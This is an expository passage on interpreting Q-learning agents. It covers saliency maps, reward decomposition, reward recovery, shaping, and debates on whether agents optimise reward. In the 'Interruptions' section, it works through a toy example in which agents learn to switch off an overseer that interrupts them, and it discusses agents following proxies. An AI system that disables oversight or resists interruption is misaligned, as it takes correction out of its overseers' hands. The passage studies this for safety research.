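People usually want to know more than which pixels matter. They see a bright patch on a saliency map over a gap in Breakout's wall and conclude that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents based on saliency maps. Researchers had backed up only three of these claims with further experiments.

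Atrey and colleagues propose making each claim falsifiable by stating which object is salient, what the agent has therefore learned to recognise, and what behaviour this leads to. They then change the game and check whether the saliency map and the behaviour change as predicted. They used Toybox, a version of several Atari games that lets a researcher move objects or edit the score. The agents used A2C, a policy-based method related to A3C.

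Researchers shifted the bricks in Breakout sideways, along with the tunnel through them. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the tunnel should have stayed about equally salient. It became less salient when they moved it left and more salient when they moved it right, so its high saliency depended on its position.

The second case was Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. One possible reading is that the agent uses the score to track where it is on its route. The researchers froze the displayed score, made it count down, occasionally reset it to zero, or replaced it with random values. Every change lowered the agent's reward over time, usually because the agent died early, so the score does matter to this agent. The changes harmed the agent to different degrees, but the score's saliency followed almost the same course under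 all four, so the saliency maps alone couldn't show which change did the most harm.

In the third case, enemies in Amidar seemed to become more salient as they came closer. When the researchers moved the enemies nearer or further away, the correlation between distance and saliency was close to zero for all five. The apparent pattern had come from watching a few memorable moments.

These are three claims about agents in two games, so they don't show how often such claims are false. They also don't prove that the maps were wrong about the pixels. The mistake was to infer from "these pixels affect the outputs" that "the agent recognises this object and uses it in this way". In the corridor, covering the sign made the outputs equal, which would happen whether the network responded to the arrow's direction or the sign's colour. Reversing the arrow would show which it was. Atrey and colleagues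 conclude that saliency maps are good for suggesting explanations, which other experiments have to test.

*Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) turns the maps of a DQN into predictions that a program can check. For each feature of the screen, the method finds the action whose output the feature supports most. In the corridor, the sign supports right, while the lamp supports both actions equally. Each feature within the agent's reach then counts as a vote for the action it supports, and the action with the most votes is the prediction. The *agreement* is the share of states in which the prediction matches the agent's real choice. On Atari games, methods that disturb the input reached higher agreement than methods based on gradients. A person has to decide which features are within reach, for example by counting the bricks between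 the paddle and a given brick. High agreement doesn't mean that the network itself adds up votes.

### Splitting a Q-value by type of reward

All these methods relate the outputs to the current screen. But an output estimates future reward, so one can also ask which rewards it consists of. In the version of the corridor with a second exit, worth 5, to the left of "far", one can split each Q-value for that square in three ways:

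| | Left from "far" | Right from "far" |
|---|---|---|
| Q-value | 5 | 9 |
| By type of reward | small exit 5, large exit 0 | small exit 0, large exit 9 |
| By time of reward | 5 on this move | 9 on the next move |
| By discounted future actions | left from "far" 1 | right from "far" 1, right from "near" 0.9 |

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, split Q-values by type of reward. Their network has a separate set of outputs for each type c, and the agent acts on the totals. The target for each part is

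y_c = r_c + γ · Q_c(s′, a⁺)

where r_c is the reward of that type and a⁺ is the action with the highest total in the next state. Subtracting the parts for one action from the parts for another gives a contrastive explanation. The agent in "far" moves right because it gains 9 from the large exit and gives up 5 from the small one.

Every part has to use the same next action, a⁺. An earlier method, HRA, uses a separate maximum for each part. In the corridor, the part for the large exit would still be 9 for moving right from "far". But the part for the small exit would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 5 = 4.05, the value of turning around afterward and leaving on the left. The total of 13.05 counts both exits, although the agent can only use one. In "near", the totals are 12.6 for left and 10 for right, so the agent turns back. It then walks between the two squares forever and collects no reward.

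Juozapaitis and colleagues saw this happen in a small grid with cliffs, gold and treasure. Their HRA agent stood directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall, because its values for staying in the game included gold as well as treasure. The grid was small enough for them to calculate the true value of every part. The values learned with the shared next action were almost exactly right, while HRA's remained far off.

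With many types of reward, the list of differences becomes hard to read. The researchers' second task, landing a simulated rocket, has eight types, including fuel for each kind of engine, a crash penalty and a reward for staying upright. They therefore also report the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. The method requires a reward that comes in known parts, and the network has to train on those parts from the beginning, so the method can't be used on a game that gives only a total score.

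*CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2024) avoids retraining the agent by recording many runs of a finished controller and training a second network to predict how much reward of each type follows an action. In the main example, the controller chooses the picture quality of a video stream. It chose medium quality in one situation and high quality in a second, similar one. LIME listed the same features for both options in both situations: recent transmission times, the sizes of recent pieces of video, and the amount of video already loaded. The predicted rewards explained the choices more clearly, because they showed that high quality would make the video stall in the first situation but not in the second.

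This method still needs known reward types and a simulator that can replay recorded network conditions. The researchers checked the method's predictions against returns from recordings held out of training. The method describes an action's real consequences, so if an overestimated output helped the action get selected, the explanation won't show the overestimate.

### Splitting a Q-value by time

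In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs Through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, Towers, Du and colleagues give an example in which a drone can fly up or down. The upper route has one treasure worth 4 points at the end, and the lower one has four coins worth 1 point each along the way. With γ = 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. You can't tell from these two numbers that both routes bring 4 points. Splitting each Q-value by time step gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26 for up and 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81 for down, which shows that the drone goes down only because the coins come sooner.

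To learn such lists, the network has N + 1 outputs for each action, one for each of the next N rewards and one for everything later. The target for the first output is the reward the agent received. For most of the others, it is γ times the previous entry in the list for the best action in the next state. When Towers and colleagues trained the network only on the total, the individual entries came out wrong, as expected, since many different lists have the same sum.

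In one study, researchers started from trained Atari DQNs and trained new networks to imitate them while predicting each of the next 40 rewards separately. On Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man, the new agents scored close to the originals, and the sums of their outputs were close to the original Q-values. In one Space Invaders state, the network predicted a reward every eight or nine steps. The first peaks in the predicted rewards were sharp and the later ones were spread over several steps, so the timing of distant rewards was less certain.

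Comparing the rewards a network predicts for two actions, and when it expects them, can help explain its choice. In a Seaquest example, the network predicted an early reward if the agent fired at once and a slightly later one if it waited, with no difference after that. According to these predictions, the choice affected only the timing of the reward. One can also draw a saliency map for a single future reward. In a Breakout example, the ball mattered most for the next reward, and the remaining bricks mattered more for a reward 40 steps away.

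The checks on scores and total Q-values don't test the timing, because a list with the wrong timing can still have the right sum. Towers and colleagues support the timing with examples that fit how the games work. They ran no user study. The explanations also describe the retrained network, which may differ from the original on the decision someone wants to explain.

### Why the outputs don't reveal the expected outcome

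All of these decompositions require extra training because the outputs alone don't contain the information. Suppose a second task has the same states and moves as the original corridor, but every move ends the episode at once and pays 8.1 for left or 9 for right in "far", and 8.1 for left or 10 for right in "near". A perfectly trained network has the same four outputs in both tasks, so no analysis of those outputs can distinguish the tasks. In the corridor, the 9 for right in "far" means a step into "near" followed by a reward of 10, while in the second task it means an immediate reward of 9.

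Yau, Russell and Hadfield argue the same point with a single task in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* The first move leads to one of two states. In each state, one action brings a reward of 2 and the other a reward of 1. Without discounting, both first moves have an optimal value of 2, so the value of the starting state doesn't show which route produced it. They conclude that, in general, no method can recover the expected outcomes from a finished Q-function.

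The argument applies to someone who has only the values. Someone with a simulator could run the greedy agent and watch where it goes, but that would show what happens under the real rules, and the values the network learned from its training data may reflect something else. Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of recorded hands. It stopped drawing cards too early because its values gave too much weight to losing by going over 21. A simulation with a normal deck would not have revealed that error.

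Their solution is to record the expected future during training. Next to each Q-value, the program keeps a table H(s, a) with one entry for every pair of state and action in the task. At each update, it moves this table towards

1 for the pair (s, a) + γ · H(s′, a⁺)

where a⁺ is the greedy action in s′. Each entry is then the expected number of times the agent will take that action in that state, discounted for delay. In the corridor, the table for moving right from "far" has 1 for that move and 0.9 for moving right from "near". Multiplying each entry by the reward for its move and adding up the results gives 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is the Q-value.

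If both tables start at zero and receive the same updates, this equality holds after every update, even while the Q-values are still wrong. The record therefore describes the future on which the current Q-values are based. Yau and colleagues proved the equality for tables and confirmed it numerically. For a DQN, they train a second network to produce H. That network starts from its own random weights, so the equality is no longer guaranteed, and they warn that H could include an outcome that did not contribute to the Q-value.

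Subtracting one action's record from another's shows how their outcomes differ. In a task where a taxi collects a passenger, the best two moves in one state had values of 7.71 and 7.08, and the difference between their records showed two separate routes to the passenger. In another state, the difference between the best two moves' records showed that the second-best move would have left the taxi stuck where it was.

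The three test tasks were blackjack, balancing a pole and the taxi. Each had few states, or states that the researchers had grouped into a small number. An Atari game has far too many possible screens to give each one its own entry. Yau and colleagues suggest counting visits to a short list of recognisable situations instead, such as chess positions with a pinned piece, but they leave this for future work.

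## What a Q-network shows about an agent's aims

A Q-network's outputs alone don't show which outcomes they represent. Someone who also knows where each action leads can calculate the reward that the outputs imply. Researchers disagree about whether the agent pursues that reward, and the calculation doesn't settle it.

### Recovering the reward from Q-values

Rearranging the Bellman optimality equation gives the average reward for taking action a in state s:

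r(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ · E[ maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′) ]

The subtracted term is the discounted value of the state that the action leads to, so whatever remains must be the reward for the action itself. In the corridor:

| Move | Q* | Discounted value of the next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "far", left | 8.1 | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 | 0 |
| "far", right | 9 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0 |
| "near", left | 8.1 | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 | 0 |
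| "near", right | 10 | 0 (the episode ends) | 10 |

The subtraction separates moves that are rewarded themselves from moves that only lead to a reward. Moving right from "far" brings no reward, and the network's output for it is high only because the move leads towards the exit. Someone who assumed that a high output meant the designers had rewarded the move would be wrong about three of the four moves.

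The formula gives the correct rewards only with the right transitions and the right discount factor. The earlier task in which every move ends the episode has the same four outputs but different rewards. If someone wrongly assumed γ was 0.99, moving right from "far" would seem to carry a penalty, because 9 − 0.99 × 10 = −0.9.

With learned outputs, the formula gives the true reward plus the Bellman error. If every output for the corridor is 3 too high, the formula gives a reward of 0.3 for each move inside the corridor and 13 for leaving. After two sweeps of training, when both entries for moving left were still 0, it gives −8.1 for each of those moves, as if the designers had penalized them.

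As with language-model logits, the formula gives a matching reward for any set of outputs, even those of an untrained network, so a match is not evidence that the network has learned anything.

### Different rewards behind the same behaviour

Someone who can only watch the agent knows even less. Always moving right is the best policy in the corridor whether the reward for exiting is 1, 10 or 100. It is also the best policy if there is no reward for exiting and every move, including the last, carries a penalty of 1. The optimal values are then −2.71 for left and −1.9 for right in "far", and −2.71 and −1 in "near". Both agents make the same moves, though one could describe the agent rewarded for exiting as seeking a prize and the agent penalized for each move as trying to get out quickly.

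In a new situation, the best action could differ between the two rewards. Suppose a second exit with no prize opens to the left of "far". If each move gives a reward of −1, the best action in "far" is now to take the new exit, which has a value of −1 instead of −1.9. If reaching the old exit gives a reward of 10, the best action is still to go right. But a trained network whose input doesn't show the new exit has the same outputs as before, so the agent goes right in both cases. The difference between the two rewards affects its behaviour only after more training.

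Behaviour does rule out some rewards. For example, if the reward were 1 for every move to the right, the best policy in "near" would be to step back and forth between the squares forever, for a value of 4.74, instead of leaving for a value of 1.

### Reward shaping

Designers can use this freedom to make a task easier to learn. They choose a *potential*, Φ, which is a number for each state and is zero once the episode has ended. They then add

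F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every move. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that this *potential-based shaping* never changes which policies are optimal. When one adds up the extra rewards over a whole run, with discounting, every potential cancels except the first, which leaves −Φ(s). Every action in a state therefore loses the same amount:

shaped Q*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s)

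With a potential of 5 in "far" and 0 elsewhere, the corridor becomes:

| Move | Old reward | Added reward | New reward | New Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "far", left | 0 | 4.5 − 5 = −0.5 | −0.5 | 3.1 |
| "far", right | 0 | 0 − 5 = −5 | −5 | 4 |
| "near", left | 0 | 4.5 − 0 = 4.5 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| "near", right | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The outputs in "far" fall from 8.1 and 9 to 3.1 and 4, and the agent still moves right. The new rewards give it no net benefit for turning back, although they seem to encourage it. The agent receives 4.5 for turning back from "near" but loses 5 when it moves right from "far" on the next move, and after discounting the two amounts cancel. If the designers gave the 4.5 without the matching penalties, walking back and forth would have a value of about 23.7, and the agent would never leave.

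The task with a reward of −1 for every move can also be produced by shaping a task whose only reward is 9 at the exit, using a potential of 10 in both squares. In this corridor, an agent that seeks the reward of 9 and an agent that avoids delay would therefore rank all possible runs in the same order.

Shaping can speed up learning considerably. If the potential of each square is its optimal value, 9 for "far" and 10 for "near", the shaped rewards are −0.9 and 0 in "far" and −1.9 and 0 in "near". These are already the correct shaped Q-values, so a table that starts at zero is correct after one sweep instead of three. A network trained on the shaped rewards outputs 0 for leaving through an exit whose original reward is 10. Someone who knows the transitions can recover the shaped reward from these outputs, but also needs the potential to recover the original reward.

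### The dispute over whether agents pursue reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that reward changes the network during training, and that the trained agent generally won't have reward as its main goal. He calls reward shaping the most prominent counterexample to the idea that rewards express ultimate preferences for states and actions.

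Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if, when it must choose between getting reward without completing the task and completing the task without reward, it reliably chooses the reward. One of his examples is receiving the reward for eating pizza without eating any. The definition is about behaviour, so an agent can meet it without representing reward anywhere in its network.

His argument starts from the fact that reward and task usually go together in training. Suppose an agent gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object. Training that favours getting the reward then equally favours reaching the goal and reaching red objects. We can't tell from a high reward in training which of these the agent would pursue if they required different actions.

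In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO. *Model-free* methods don't learn to predict the next state, and *policy-gradient* methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. DQN is model-free but not a policy-gradient method, so it falls outside this scope.

The essay discusses value iteration, the repeated sweeping that produced the Q-values for the corridor. If a drug on the other side of the world brings an enormous reward, enough sweeps carry its value back to the agent's current position, and the agent sets off to get it. Turner accepts this for value iteration but denies that real agents are guaranteed to do the same, because an agent that tried every action in the real world would soon destroy itself.

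Q-learning's convergence proof has a similar condition, and an Atari agent meets it only for small departures from its usual play. With 18 actions and ε = 0.1, the chance of randomly picking a particular action is 1 in 180. For three particular actions in a row it is about 1 in 5.8 million, and for four about 1 in a billion. The 2015 agents made about 50 million decisions per game, so once ε had fallen to 0.1, random picks alone would probably never have found a reward that required four specific moves in a row that the agent wouldn't otherwise make.

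In the discussion of the essay, a critic objected that training uses gradient descent to find policies that get a lot of reward, so it should favor policies that choose actions for their expected reward. Turner replied that this describes simple policy-gradient training but not DQN, whose loss changes with the data its own policy collects.

He described an agent that has learned to collect raspberries worth 1 each and stays out of a maze that contains a blueberry worth 100. The agent never experiences the blueberry, so no update teaches it to enter the maze. Turner imagined an agent that avoids the maze deliberately because it foresees that the blueberry would change its goals. Another critic answered that an agent with that much foresight would also foresee the reward and go to get it. An ordinary DQN doesn't have this foresight, but it could still miss the blueberry if it explored too little.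 If rewards were clipped as they were for the Atari agents, the blueberry would count for no more than a raspberry.

Seth Herd, who has a background in cognitive neuroscience, argues the opposite about more capable systems in an answer to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024). He expects that if agents predict the outcomes of their actions and choose among them by predicted reward, they will optimise for reward more strictly the better they reason. He describes model-free agents as having only a limited, habitual kind of agency. Herd concedes that he is arguing from theory, not experiments.

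But the line between the two kinds of agent isn't sharp. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that one can decode a plan from the internal activity of a model-free agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The plan includes which squares the agent will approach and from which direction, and the agent refines it step by step. That agent was an actor-critic, which learns a policy and a value function together, so the result doesn't show that a DQN makes such plans.

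For a DQN, much of the dispute depends on whether training has stopped. A finished network receives no rewards, so if someone removes the reward of 10 from the exit, its outputs stay the same and the agent keeps walking there. In a table that is still being trained, the entry for leaving falls to 0 in the next sweep, and the agent turns back from "near". Q-learning closely tracks reward during training, but the finished agent acts on estimates learned from past rewards. By Turner's definition, calling the finished agent a reward optimizer would require evidence that these estimates still track reward when reward no longer matches the task.

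### Interruptions and modified actions

Turner allows that the choice of learning algorithm might affect what an agent ends up pursuing. The training target lets us calculate one such effect, how an agent learns to respond when someone interferes with it.

Suppose the wall to the left of "far" has an exit that pays 8, and an overseer stands in "near". Half the time, when the agent is in "near", the overseer moves it back to "far" instead of letting it choose. In "far" the agent can also use one move to switch the overseer off, and its input shows whether the overseer is on. Without interruptions, going right from "far" is worth 9. The table gives the learned values in "far" while the overseer is on, leaving out occasional random moves:

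| Learning method | Right | Left exit | Switch off the overseer | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, forced move recorded as the action | 9 | 8 | 8.1 | right |
| Q-learning, agent's intended move recorded as the action | 7.78 | 8 | 8.1 | switch off |
| Two-step Q-learning, forced move recorded | 7.78 | 8 | 8.1 | switch off |
| SARSA, forced move recorded | 7.78 | 8 | 8.1 | switch off |

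In the first row, a forced move counts as an ordinary example of moving left from "near". The target for going right from "far" uses the maximum Q-value in "near", as if the agent will be free to leave, so it never accounts for the overseer. The agent keeps going right despite the interruptions and gets an average return of 7.56, although the left exit would give it 8.

SARSA's target uses the action that actually follows, so it includes the moves the overseer forces. SARSA avoided the edge of the cliff for the same reason, although there the moves came from random exploration instead of an overseer. Once the value of going right falls to 7.78, it's worth using a move to disable the overseer first.

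Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proved general results of this kind in 2016, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*. Q-learning can converge to the policy that would be best without interruptions. Ordinary SARSA doesn't have this property, but they describe a modified version that does. Interruptions must still leave the agent enough chances to explore. If the overseer in the corridor intervened every time, the agent would never leave through the exit from "near", so training would not correct its output for that move.

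In 2021, Eric Langlois and Tom Everitt extended the analysis to any case in which the agent executes a different action from the one its policy selected. Q-learning ignores such modifications, while other algorithms learn, to varying degrees, to avoid the ones that lower their reward. Methods that search directly for the policy with the highest actual return, such as evolutionary search, adapt fully.

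The second and third rows show that knowing an agent uses Q-learning isn't enough. If the replay buffer records the action the agent intended, the interruption looks like a risk of moving right from "near", and taking the maximum no longer removes its effect. Multi-step targets also reflect what happens after the first action, including forced moves, so the λ-returns in PQN would include some of the overseer's effect too.

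The outputs also depend on how the program records a shutdown. Suppose the overseer shuts the agent down in half of its attempts to leave "near". If the program stores each shutdown as the end of an episode with no reward, the output for leaving falls from 10 to 5, and the agent learns to stay away. If the program discards those transitions, the output stays at 10.

All four agents have the same rewards, so the reward alone can't explain why three of them disable the overseer. Those three don't need a concept of an overseer to do this, because switching it off leads to states with higher values. The first agent's tolerance of interruptions isn't a sign of deference. These calculations assume that the values are stored in a table. In a DQN, forced moves also change the mix of examples in the replay buffer and can shift other outputs through the shared weights, so the result for tables is only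 a prediction about the network.

### Outputs that follow a proxy

A case like Turner's red object can arise in Q-learning. Suppose the corridor's exit is sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, and a green lamp always hangs above it. One network might respond to the opening in the wall and another to the lamp. Both can match every training target exactly, so we can't tell them apart by their loss.

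If someone hangs the lamp at the closed end, the second network still outputs 10 for moving towards it from the square below. The agent walks into the wall repeatedly and gets no reward. The training target for each bump is only 0.9 times the current output, so further training would correct the error, but a network that is no longer being trained would repeat it forever. The lamp is a *proxy*, something that accompanied reward in training and that the agent still follows when it no longer does.

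Annasamy and Sycara (2019) give evidence that this happens in agents trained by Q-learning, in *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*. They built a modified network, i-DQN, whose final layers are easier to inspect. The network summarises each screen in 256 numbers and compares this summary with 20 stored summaries, or *keys*, for each action. Every key has a fixed value between −25 and 25. An action's Q-value is the average of its keys' values, with more weight on the keys that match the screen best. If 80% of the weight is on a key with value 10 and 20% on a key with value 5, the Q-value is 9.

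Another part of the network learns to turn summaries back into pictures, so Annasamy and Sycara could draw what each key stands for. In Ms. Pac-Man, the pictures for a value of 25 showed yellow blobs in different places for different actions. They suspected that the network had memorised positions of the player's figure and the action that went with each.

They tested this by choosing actions according to how closely the screen resembled the pictures. These choices matched the agent's real ones at most 31% of the time, compared with about 11% for random guesses among nine actions. A match of 80% to 90% would have supported the idea of memorised positions. The low figure might mean that the idea is wrong, or that the pictures are poor because the part that draws them was never trained on the keys.

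Altering the games gave clearer results. The researchers added a pellet next to a path the agent had followed in training. The agent went past without collecting it and repeated its old moves. In Space Invaders, the agent had learned to clear a triangular formation of ships by shooting from the far left. When the researchers turned the triangle upside down, the agent used the same strategy and failed to clear the ships.

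"The agent tries to collect pellets" would have described the first agent's training games well but wrongly predicted how it would respond to the new pellet. Annasamy and Sycara conclude that the network's features are shallow and don't capture how objects interact. They argue that training gives the network no incentive to learn these interactions if features specific to familiar situations are enough to fit the Q-values. Their evidence is a few hand-made examples, tested on a network with an unusual architecture after only 10 million frames of training. It shows that an agent can score highly and still fail in this way, but not how common the failure is in standard DQNs.

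*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) measures on a larger scale whether agents that earn reward have learned what the task is about. The agents were trained with A2C and PPO, not Q-learning. Each task has a hidden state that can change with each symbol in a sequence. In the parity task, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. The agent chooses about half of the symbols, the rest are random, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if the final number of 1s is even.

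Allchin then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts the hidden state from the network's activity. The probe failed to recover the state well enough in 86 of 103 tasks of one type, in which no symbol leads from two different states to the same one. Most of these agents also earned little reward, and high reward without a readable state was rare. So in these small tasks, an agent that did well had usually learned the state too, which is some evidence against assuming that every high-scoring agent relies on a proxy.

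The experiments also show that shaping can change what a network learns, even though it doesn't change the optimal policy. On parity, after ordinary PPO training, the probe beat always guessing the most common state by 13 to 20 percentage points. Shaping with a potential based on the exact optimal values raised that margin to 30 points. On a task with three hidden states, however, the margin was 35 points with shaping and 34 with the better of two ordinary PPO settings.

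### Features inside trained networks

In 2016, Tom Zahavy, Nir Ben-Zrihem and Shie Mannor published *Graying the black box*, one of the first detailed studies of the inside of DQNs. They mapped the internal activity of agents for three Atari games onto a plane, placing states with similar activity close together. They found that the networks grouped game states in a hierarchy, and they used the groups to describe the agents' strategies. Such a group shows which situations a network represents similarly, but not that the agent has a goal of reaching any of them.

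Such groups aren't always easy to see. When Annasamy and Sycara made similar maps, the states of an ordinary Double DQN were hard to separate, but those of i-DQN formed clear clusters around its keys. These clusters partly reflect i-DQN's design, which compares every state with a small set of keys. Giving more weight to drawing accurate pictures, which make the network easier to inspect, improved the pictures but lowered the score on Ms. Pac-Man by about 45%.

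*Local Reinforcement Learning with Action-Conditioned Root Mean Squared Q-Functions* (2025) examines the hidden units of a Q-network that differs from a standard DQN in its training method and in taking a possible action as part of its input. In a simplified version of Breakout, these units were more active when the proposed action was the right one for catching the ball, and different units responded to different actions. The method uses the overall size of the activity as the Q-value, so greater activity for better actions is largely a direct result of the training. The specialised units are more informative, though they too may depend on this unusual design.

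*Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Norton, 2026) examines policy-based agents trained with PPO. Norton gave them the same convolutional layers as the 2015 DQN, but left these layers at their random starting weights and trained only the later ones. Of the 64 units in the next layer, the agents used 1 to 3 for a version of Pong without randomness, 19 to 26 for Breakout and 42 for Space Invaders. When the convolutional layers were trained too, 52 to 64 units were active in these games.

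In one Pong agent with three active units, Norton could distinguish units that separated the actions from units that tracked the value of the state. This resembles the split between advantage and value in a dueling network, although this network's design did not require it. Silencing the active units reduced the agents to random play, but this result is less informative than it seems because the remaining units were already almost silent and carried hardly any information about the screen. Norton also tested only a small number of agents, and the clear division between units appeared in a network with random convolutional layers, not in one trained end to end.

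What an agent represents can also depend on extra training objectives. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) studies PPO agents with memory that search for food in a simulated world. A decoder could read an agent's position from its internal activity only if training included a separate task of predicting it. Agents trained on reward alone performed worse, and the decoder did no better than chance at reading their position, even though knowing it would have helped them find food.
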